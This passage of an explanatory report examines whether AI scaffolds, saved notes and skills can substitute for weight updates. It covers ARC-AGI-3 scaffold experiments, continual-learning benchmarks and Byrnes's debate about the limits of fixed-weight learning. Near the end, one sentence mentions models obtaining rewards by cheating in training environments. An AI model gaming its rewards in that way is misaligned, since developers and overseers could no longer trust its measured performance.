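The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the practice games but by only 2.80 on the held-out games, from 24.54 to 27.34. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero or a useful improvement. Fifteen of the 27 series improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse.

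Some of these changes were due to chance, since ten runs of one unchanged scaffold produced scores from 43.4 to 55.4. But the largest changes were probably real. Lehmann and Vahdati reran the first and last versions of two scaffolds three times each. The scaffold that had improved greatly gained an average of 30.8 points, and the one that had deteriorated lost an average of 16.6.

The models never kept an earlier version, even when a revision performed worse. Choosing whichever of the three versions did best on the practice games would have raised the average held-out gain to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test. *Self-Harness* (2026) gives some support for screening revisions. Its system accepted a change only after checking that it had not damaged existing abilities, and success on held-out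 tasks rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. But held-out tasks from the same programming benchmark closely resemble the practice tasks, while each ARC-AGI-3 game has its own rules.

The experiment also tested whether a better scaffold could make up for a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffolds raised the scores of two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, by only 1 to 6 points over the scaffolds those models had built for themselves. Terra and Luna still scored 19 to 26 points below Sol. Mingbird helped weak models much more, probably because they could already do most of its tasks once something kept them working. In the ARC games, the player has to work out unfamiliar rules, and Sol's scaffolds could not do enough of this for the weaker models. Weak scaffolds also held back Sol, which scored about 25 points lower in scaffolds that Claude Sonnet 5 had written than in its own.

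Claude Opus 5 averaged 39.95 on the held-out games in scaffolds it had revised itself, but it scored 100 on the same games in Tycho, a scaffold developed with human guidance. GPT-6 Astra, a newer and stronger model, scores 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple scaffold. Here a weaker model with an excellent scaffold clearly matched a stronger one with a simple scaffold, although the scores come from separate evaluations.

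Opus had more resources in Tycho than in the scaffolds it built itself. Tycho called the model about 600 times per game, compared with about 18 times in Opus's own scaffolds. Tycho's developers had also used all 25 games to choose between designs. But spending more would not necessarily have closed the gap. Another human-guided system using Sol scored 99.86 at about $26 per game, while two of Sol's own first scaffolds cost $31 to $38 per game and scored about 44.

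### How fast does training improve?

Scaffold designers are trying to match a moving target. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much computation each year to train a model of the same ability. At that rate, a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of $G$ is worth

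$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln 6}$$

years of progress. A gain of 10, the lower bound for LATS, comes to about 15 months.

This conversion is rough and tends to overstate the scaffold's value. The gain from LATS applies to one programming benchmark, while better training usually helps on many kinds of task. A scaffold's gain also happens only once, so to keep an old model level with new ones, designers would have to find another sixfold gain every year, or a larger one if developers also increased the computation they used for training. If the new models can use the same scaffold, the old one would fall behind again.

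Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

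Neither account isolates the effect of the learning algorithm. Algorithmic progress here means any improvement in models that extra training computation does not explain. It can come from a better rule for adjusting the weights, a better network design, better data or better choices about what to reward. Better data alone can have a large effect. Among the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed, further training on carefully cleaned scientific text had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks.

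Scaffolds can contribute to this progress too, because developers also use them in training. If using them this way reduces the computation a new model needs, an estimate like Ho and colleagues' would include the saving in algorithmic progress, even if the training method had not changed.

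## Can notes and memory replace changes to the weights?

Better training improves the next model, but people have to work with the current one. That model keeps what it learns about a job only if the scaffold saves it. People who follow AI closely disagree about whether saved notes are good enough to replace changes to the weights.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that notes and memory can't replace changes to the weights. Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, had spent over a hundred hours building small tools around language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts, and rated the results five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, it began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but it lost this feel for his style when the session ended. He compared leaving notes for the next session to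 teaching the saxophone by letting a student play until they make a mistake, sending them away, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. In his analogy, no student learns to play from the instructions, however good they get.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks models already learn quickly from context, but hardly anyone has put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model can read. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to roughly 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window, though he hadn't tried it. He expects systems with more context and better retrieval to look indistinguishable from continual learning, even if they work differently from people.

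*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how long a model could keep adding notes before its context window fills up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model needs half of it for the task at hand. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes on each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then a new model may be available, which can inherit the notes, compress them and carry on. The post acknowledges that this scheme adds to the model's knowledge but not its intelligence, which improves only when developers train the next model.

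A second post, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, also says that notes may be enough for any practical purpose. But it suggests that a model learning from context may only recombine ideas it already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. Steven Byrnes has turned a similar worry into an argument about what is possible in principle.

### How a scaffold remembers

A scaffold can load a short notes file, such as Claude Code's, at the start of every session. If the notes are too long for that, it has to search them and give the model only the passages that best match the new task, judged by shared words or similar meaning. If the search misses a note saying that the project measures login times in seconds, the agent may use the wrong unit again.

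Summaries of a long session can lose important details too. Patel found that Claude Code often undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out why they had made it.

A skill is a more permanent note about how to do a certain type of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) defines it as a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates and worked examples. The agent opens the folder when it is relevant to a task.

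Software can also revise a prompt automatically. According to *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026), early methods searched many versions of a prompt using only their scores, while newer ones also use written feedback. One newer method, GEPA, tries the current prompt on some tasks, and a model reflects on the results and proposes a new version. GEPA then scores that version on a small set of tasks and keeps the best versions for the next round. Another, ACE, keeps a list of short lessons called a playbook. After a batch of tasks, a model marks each lesson as helpful, harmful or neutral, then adds, keeps or drops lessons. Editing lessons separately is less likely to lose useful details than rewriting the whole playbook.

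### Who should write the notes?

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks, 81 of which would take a human specialist at least an hour. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models' training already covers those two fields well.

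In three of the combinations, the models also wrote skills for themselves before attempting each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| | No skills | Skills written by people | Skills written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 |

The models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. Sometimes they never opened the skills. Writing them also took effort away from the task, and some contained mistakes stated with confidence. *SoK* (2026) reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

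These results are weak evidence about notes based on experience. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the models wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. They had no results to learn from, so they could only write down what they already believed. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. On the same benchmark, an agent solved 60.7% of the tasks with these skills, compared with 56.4% with skills written by people and 45.5% with none. Models can therefore produce better notes than people do if they have a way to improve them. But the system built its skills for particular tasks, so we don't know how useful they would be for others.

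Even a good skill helps only if it gets into the model's context. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that skills help much less when the agent must choose which ones to load and the right ones are mixed with distracting ones from a collection of 34,000. An agent that kept writing notes for years would have the same problem finding the relevant ones.

### Can models learn new material from text?

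Notes are useful only if a model can learn from what it reads. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 500 documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, the documents contain material that can't have been in the models' training data, such as fictional legal systems, invented games and new financial instruments. When the benchmark came out in February 2026, models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. On tasks that required working out a law from data, the average was 11.8%.

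The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. Tasks have about 17 requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 17% of the tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since February, so the scores are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

More elaborate memory does not seem to solve the problem. In July 2026, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* reported that twelve methods of managing context gave limited gains over putting the whole document in the prompt. It also traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or document, usually an explicit statement. The models already had the information, so better retrieval could not have helped much.

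### Ways of changing the weights

The alternative to notes is to keep training the model on what happens during use. Ordinary fine-tuning takes examples with known answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Online reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts instead. In GRPO, a common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The training signal for that attempt is

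$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success gets a signal of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts fail, the signals are zero and the model learns nothing.

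Distillation trains one model to imitate another. In self-distillation, both are copies of the same model, but only the teacher can see the notes from a session. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $c$ is what the teacher learned during the session, $\pi$ gives each model's probabilities for the next token, and $D$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. If training succeeds, the student behaves as if it had read the notes. Patel considers this method promising in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) because it doesn't need a checker and gives the model feedback on every token rather than one score at the end.

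Some methods write text into weights more directly. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network to turn a document into a small set of extra weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without seeing it again. In test-time training, the model adjusts some of its weights as it reads. TTT-Discover similarly updates weights during a mathematical search. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a Google design called Hope, in which different parts of the network change at different speeds. In one test, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of the first language when it started the second, but with three speeds of memory it kept nearly all of the first.

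Both approaches have practical drawbacks. In a standard model, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the text's length. *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2026) treats this as a barrier to keeping a lifetime of experience in context. Long contexts also need a lot of computer memory. Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. A million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model itself, although newer designs compress this. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens holds at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots.

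Separate weights for each user are also expensive, because companies save money by serving many people at once from the same weights. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says that a large company could run its own version efficiently, but that an individual might get less than a hundredth of the usual efficiency.

### Repeated work in one place

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested notes against weight changes in conditions that resemble a steady job. An agent worked through a series of tasks in one environment, such as a software project or database. The researchers scored its first attempts at each task before letting it learn from them, so every score measured what earlier tasks had taught it. The agent learned only from its own attempts and their results.

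The notes were complete records of earlier attempts, because previous work had found that raw records can beat purpose-built memory systems. The table gives average success rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, over five different task orders. For these runs, the notes included only successful attempts, and the scaffold stopped adding records when it ran out of space.

| Environment | Neither | GRPO only | Notes only | Both |
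|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software project | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Apps for managing files | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Notes alone brought more than twice the gain of weight changes alone. The database was the only environment where weight changes did about as well as notes. It had 44 tasks instead of 21 or 22, so weight changes may need more experience before they help. The 2.2-point advantage of using both is small enough to be partly luck. Self-distillation without notes slightly lowered the average, to 27.1%, so not every way of changing the weights helps.

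The notes saved the agent from rediscovering how its environment worked, but they also led it to skip checks. On the database, it increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. Adding GRPO to the notes restored many of these checks. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt with notes alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without checking. With notes and GRPO, it calculated the correct share of $29.75 and confirmed the requests before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 with notes alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the improvement.

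### When the work or the world changes

Notes do less well when the work changes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, gave eight methods the same sequences of training stages and tested the model on every stage after each one. All but one of the experiments used Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The methods were:

- GEPA and ACE, which revise the prompt.
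- Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT, a form of distillation that pulls the model towards its own previous version as it learns.
- GRPO and SDPO, which train on the model's own attempts. SDPO teaches it to prefer its better answers to its worse ones, and Harrington and colleagues discuss it together with the distillation methods.
- Cartridges, which trains a compact substitute for a long text and leaves the original weights alone, and In-place TTT, which adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

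One sequence moved from software tool use to financial questions to biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE was slightly more stable but showed the same pattern. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Cartridges and In-place TTT showed little steady improvement.

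GEPA's loss is limited evidence against notes, because its single prompt had to serve every type of work and the biology stage overwrote advice about finance. The experiment didn't test a scaffold that saves the finance prompt in a file and reloads it for financial questions. That would prevent the forgetting, as long as the scaffold could recognise which prompt a task needed.

Another sequence tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and on facts that hadn't, with scores from 0 to 1. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 at the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 0.016 above the original model on changed facts, with a gain of 0.062 at the second stage, without damaging performance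 on the unchanged ones. Harrington and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning handles changed facts best.

A cleaner version of the test in the appendix weakens this conclusion. It left out the many Wikipedia edits that had only changed formatting and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. On this version, SDFT and SDPO did almost no damage to unchanged facts. SDFT still failed to learn the new facts, but SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model. GRPO's advantage over distillation therefore depends on the distillation method, and none of the scores was good. None of the eight methods could look up the current Wikipedia page, which is how most people would expect an agent to handle a changed fact.

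The stock market task tested whether a model could find a faint pattern over several years. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Before training, it was right about half the time. With GEPA, ACE and GRPO, the model got worse at predicting later years. GEPA's revised prompts contained only generic advice about financial analysis. GRPO did poorly because its rewards were noisy. A share may rise for reasons unrelated to the report, and every attempt that guessed "up" is then rewarded. With SDFT, accuracy on later years rose to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, so a score like that in a single year could be luck.

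Notes did help in the last setting, where each step of a job depended on the one before. For example, an agent might have to create an email label, rename it and then apply it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a larger model's successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0% on jobs of the same length, but only to 6.7% on ten-step jobs. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the models and the sources of experience differed.

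*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei et al., 2026) argues that prioritizing old knowledge can make a learner slower to adapt when its surroundings change. This may be why SDFT did well across separate subjects but failed to learn new facts. When a lesson is easy to state, notes avoid this conflict between keeping old knowledge and adapting, because an agent can replace one line and leave the rest alone.

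So far, notes have been enough, and have often worked better than weight changes, when an agent returns to the same environment and needs facts or procedures it can write down. They have not been enough when one set of instructions had to cover unrelated kinds of work, or when the lesson was a weak pattern spread over thousands of pages. None of these experiments tested the case Patel cares about most, in which an agent spends months learning one person's taste. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Patel's essay that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had made this easy to use.

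### How the forecasts have fared

Lambert predicted in 2025 that systems would manage context much better in 2026, but that learning from context would not feel like rapid adaptation until 2027. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also forecast that notes would become quite useful over the same two years. The results from Mirtaheri and colleagues fit both forecasts. Coding agents also improved greatly without learning on the job. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Karpathy credited better models, so the improvement is evidence that fixed-weight agents can become far more useful, but not that notes made the difference. It supports Greenblatt's view that something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding agents back on most tasks.

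In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years. By June 2026, the successful products he cited were narrow. Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits, updates its weights using more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing from every user, which is what suggestions people accept. He had not seen a model that learned different things for different users.

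*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expected methods like Hope to appear in leading models before long. The published tests it describes used small models, with at most 8 billion weights. NVIDIA hoped researchers would use test-time training to find a basic solution to long contexts in 2026, but its own tests used models with only 3 billion weights.

The most important forecast dates are still in the future. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds that AI would learn this well by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research first. Patel's current scenario for late 2027 relies heavily on context. An agent works alongside someone for a week, learning within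 its context window, and if the person approves of the result, training moves what it learned into the weights.

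## Is there a limit to what a model with fixed weights can learn from text?

Patel's scenario depends on learning within a context window, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that the deeper kinds of learning can happen there. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that a fixed-weight model can keep track of new information but can't build new knowledge on top of it, no matter how long its context window is or how good its notes are. He adds that this doesn't mean language models are stupid or could never become superintelligent.

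### Copying a learner

Byrnes's standard example of real learning is DeepMind's 2013 deep Q network. It started with random weights, and a fixed rule adjusted them as it played Atari games. It became good at the games without seeing an expert play. Byrnes thinks human brains learn in a broadly similar way, with new concepts building on earlier ones.

He then imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to copy such a learner. The transformer is trained on a record of a deep Q network playing the game Breakout, from its first random moves to skilled play a million rounds later, and learns to predict each move. The developers then freeze its weights and let it play by making the moves it predicts. Byrnes thinks that, unlike the original, the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves or find strategies it had never seen, even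 if all those moves fitted in its context window. The deep Q network improved because its weights kept changing. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing its input.

An ideal imitator could do this. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method, considers every possible program, so with enough data it would find the deep Q network's own learning algorithm and run it. But it needs unlimited computing power. Ordinary training searches only among the calculations a transformer can do, and Byrnes doubts that these include running a second learning algorithm for millions of steps. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learner will know after millions of updates is to perform them.

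A reader asked whether the argument still applies to current language models, since developers also train them with reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that no kind of training would get around the problem. He accepts that learning in context can imitate a few changes to the weights, much as Dherin and colleagues found. He therefore thinks future models might match what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute, but doubts they could match what the same group could work out in a hundred years.

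### The sealed country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to Byrnes, Amodei thinks longer context windows alone might give these geniuses the learning they need. Byrnes imagines sealing such a country off for the equivalent of a century. He thinks human geniuses would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy in that time, but fixed-weight models would not, because they could not make sense of a whole new field that existed only as text in their context windows.

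One reader objected that people need data too, since babies sealed in a room for a century would not learn to talk. Chollet made a similar point about children who grow up in the wild. But Byrnes's comparison is fair because his geniuses enter the room as educated adults, just as the models enter after training.

Another reader asked why an agent would not be learning if it kept adding new knowledge to a database. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical about Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who has a database of a thousand modern textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up a safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser, a pulse, or a beam diameter is. He would need years of study before the database became useful, and that study would change his brain.

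A third reader proposed treating a whole line of models as the learner, since each version trains partly on what happened to the last. This broadens what counts as the learner, much as Barack and Jaegle did with intelligence. Byrnes agrees that repeated retraining is real continual learning, because it changes the weights. But he doubts that a sealed group of models could get far by training on their own conclusions, because they would also train on their mistakes and become more confident in them. A proof checker can catch such mistakes in mathematics, but human mathematicians made progress for centuries without one.

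### The linear algebra test

In Byrnes's other, more precise thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training text. Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. After training, the developers put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window, give it a scratchpad, and ask it hard questions that the textbooks don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however much it wrote. He says nobody has run this experiment.

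His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns the list (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times the original. Mathematicians call (1, 1) an eigenvector of the matrix because the matrix only stretches it. To understand that definition, a reader needs to know what a matrix is and then how to multiply a list by one. Later chapters use eigenvectors to define other concepts.

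A human student learns this material by studying for weeks or months. The model's weights stay fixed as it reads, but her brain changes, so by the time she reaches eigenvectors she no longer has to think about what a matrix is.

### Why the number of layers matters

A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, $L$. The activations of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ depend on the activations of that token and all earlier ones at the layer below:

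$$h_t^{(\ell)}=f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(0)}$ stands for the token itself, and $f_\ell$ is the calculation that layer $\ell$'s weights perform. Every step goes up by one layer, so a result from layer 7 cannot reach layer 4, even at a later token. A longer text lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but the longest chain of calculations between the text and the next token is still $L$ steps. If a model had 100 layers and an idea took 300 steps, each needing the result of the one before, the model could not get from the raw text to the idea in one pass.

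In Byrnes's test, a model that had not trained on linear algebra would have to work out matrices, matrix multiplication and eigenvectors from the textbook, in that order, before it could start on the question. He thinks this takes more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. A model that trained on linear algebra avoids most of this work because its weights already contain the concept of a matrix. Its early layers can recognise the word, which leaves the later layers free for the problem.

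One reader who shared this concern described learning as a sequence of small corrections, each starting from the result of the last. In one pass, a transformer with $D$ layers can imitate at most a number of corrections proportional to $D$, no matter how much text it has.

### Writing as a way around the limit

A commenter named Alex replied that the model does not have to do everything in one pass. Whenever it writes a token, the result of its last layer becomes an input to its first. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 100,000 steps in sequence.

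Alex also argued that there is not much difference in principle between changing the weights and adding to the stored activations. While a model writes, the software running it keeps certain activations from earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which later tokens can draw on. If the model writes a good explanation of what a matrix is, the activations at the final full stop might sum up the idea, and later tokens could look it up as easily as something in the weights. Alex conceded that current models are bad at this and that ordinary pre-training might never teach it. But reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that it can use, for trying several versions, and for noticing when it has failed to understand one.

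Mathematical results support the claim about longer chains. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that take a few parallel steps if it must answer immediately. If it first writes $T$ intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates could solve. In experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as finding the combined effect of a series of rearrangements, especially for models with few layers.

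*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that intermediate steps add little to what a transformer can compute if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but much more if it grows in proportion to the length. For an input of a million tokens, that is roughly the difference between 20 steps and a million. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of such results, therefore treats output length as a computational resource.

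These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also count steps but don't account for how much information passes from one step to the next. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activations at the last layer consist of thousands of numbers. Another reader pointed out the store does not remove this bottleneck. The activations it keeps for the lowest layers contain little more than the words themselves. Those for the higher layers are richer, but only the higher layers of later tokens can use them. Alex agreed with this description but thought models might manage with the written tokens alone.

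Some evidence suggests that stored activations can do work people usually expect of weights. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing long texts with compact, trained key-value caches lets a system handle 26 times as much work in the same time without losing quality. However, a learning algorithm produced these caches from the documents in advance. The result shows how much a cache can hold, but not that a model could fill one equally well just by reading.

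### What remained in dispute

Byrnes answered that whatever the model writes is only more text. The textbooks and the scratchpad together make an "extended textbook", which the model must read in one pass to produce a useful next token. The real textbooks presumably already explain that a matrix is a linear transformation, so another explanation in the model's own words should not help much. A student's notes help her because she learned while writing them. If she could send them back to herself before the course began, she would still need weeks of study.

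Byrnes says that the model reads the extended textbook "with fresh eyes" on every pass. This overstates the amount of work, because the model stores the results of its earlier calculations instead of repeating them, but it is right about depth. The stored results are the same ones the model would get by rereading the whole text, so storing them does not lengthen the chain of calculations.

Byrnes's conclusion is still stronger than his argument supports. It requires that no possible text could explain eigenvectors to a model with fixed weights in one pass, and Alex thought such a text was hard to rule out. A model also may not need to grasp the whole subject at every token. To multiply two matrices, it needs only the rule for combining rows and columns, and it can write down each result before starting on the next. MAKER solved a million-move puzzle this way, with each call handling only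 one move, but its designers supplied the strategy. Byrnes's argument is most persuasive for that kind of work, where someone has to understand a new subject well enough to see which step is worth taking.

Alex's second reply was that, even if Byrnes is right, automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as a new linear algebra. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, models learn them in training, and many improvements to AI need little beyond them. Alex was not sure that Byrnes disagreed, and the exchange did not settle the question. If Alex is right, fixed-weight models could help design the better learning algorithm that Byrnes says they lack.

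Another reader asked whether the same argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out a model that could do eight hours of a programmer's work. Such work includes getting to know an unfamiliar codebase, which looks like learning. Byrnes replied that it doesn't have to be learning, and suggested that someone who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of reading day and night, could do those tasks by recombining what they already knew.

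That reply makes his view harder to test, because anything a model does can be called recombination afterwards. Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, made this complaint to Byrnes in a February 2026 interview. Byrnes accepted that the power of language models would probably have surprised him. He no longer says that they will plateau, but he still expects them to fall short of people in areas that their training data does not cover. He has also written that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis using a long chain of theta lifts, although theta lifts were already known and Alpöge chose the general approach.

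Byrnes's "can't" is partly a judgment about practicality. A reader described a different design, a network with a memory of a billion numbers that it updates after every token. Byrnes agreed that this memory could in principle imitate the billion weights of another learner, and that the updates could imitate its training. But he did not believe that developers could train a network to do this, and he thought it would run many orders of magnitude slower than the learner it imitated.

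Alex's hope that reinforcement learning would teach models to learn from their own writing also faces a practical obstacle. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* agrees that reinforcement learning would eventually produce this ability if models needed it to earn high rewards. But the commenter calls the method costly and inefficient, and notes a shortage of open-ended practice environments where models can't get rewards by cheating.

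### Why universality settles little

A computer is universal if it can run any program given enough memory and time. If a fixed-weight model is universal, it can run any learning algorithm, which seems to refute Byrnes.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved that one model with fixed weights can run any program when a scaffold gives it an external memory. Without that memory, a model that reads a limited amount of text can be in only a limited number of states, so it can't run some programs. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to a simple store of named values. In each cycle, the scaffold fetched an instruction from the store and prompted the model with it. The model's output specified which value to change and which instruction came next, and a simple text-matching program made the changes.

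With the right prompts, the system imitated a universal Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. This one has 15 internal states and two symbols. In state A, for example, if it reads a 0, it leaves the 0, moves one place right and enters state B. The model gave the correct output in all 29 cases that needed checking.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed the external memory. The model repeatedly read a few symbols at the front of a long string and added its output to the end, so the string served as the memory. This required 2,027 rules, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every one correctly from a single prompt.

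These results show that a feedback loop can extend what a model can compute. But the model's part in the 2023 system is to follow 29 rules, which a person or a simple machine could follow equally well. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed even at this, and that Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". As in Searle's Chinese room, the model can carry out a program correctly without understanding what the program is for. Byrnes makes the same point, and sets universality aside as true but unrealistic.

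Running even a small learning algorithm through calls to a language model would take centuries. Suppose a learner has a million weights and makes a million updates, each of which takes at least a million multiplications, for a total of at least a trillion. If the language model could do one multiplication per call and answer 100 calls a second, the job would take more than 300 years. In Schuurmans's system, it would take even longer at that rate, because each call changes only one symbol on the tape, which is much less work than a multiplication.

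An agent with a command line can do the same job with much less computation by writing an ordinary training program and running it on an ordinary computer, which could finish in minutes. The whole system could then learn without any change to the language model's weights. But a conventional learning algorithm would do the learning, and the agent would still need some way to use what the new network had learned.

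### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried something close to Byrnes's Breakout experiment in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded the full learning histories of reinforcement-learning agents, from poor early attempts to good later ones, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved at new tasks as its context filled with its own attempts. The researchers concluded that it had learned the learning algorithm itself.

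*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* disputes this reading of the experiments. The tasks were very simple, and a commenter on the post suggests that the model may have been repeating its previous attempt whenever that attempt went well.

Byrnes gives an example of how such results can mislead. Someone watches a friend spend an hour and twenty attempts beating the final opponent in a video game, mostly to find its weak point. The watcher then wins on the second attempt. The watcher has learned how to beat that opponent, but has not become better at learning. A transformer that improves faster than its teacher may likewise have already seen what the teacher learned.

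Byrnes proposes a simple way to tell a real learning algorithm from an imitator. Researchers could end the recordings while the teacher is still improving, then see whether the student goes on to beat the best performance it saw or levels off, as an imitator would. He has read only a few papers in this field, but he found no student that did better and suspects that researchers would have advertised such a result.

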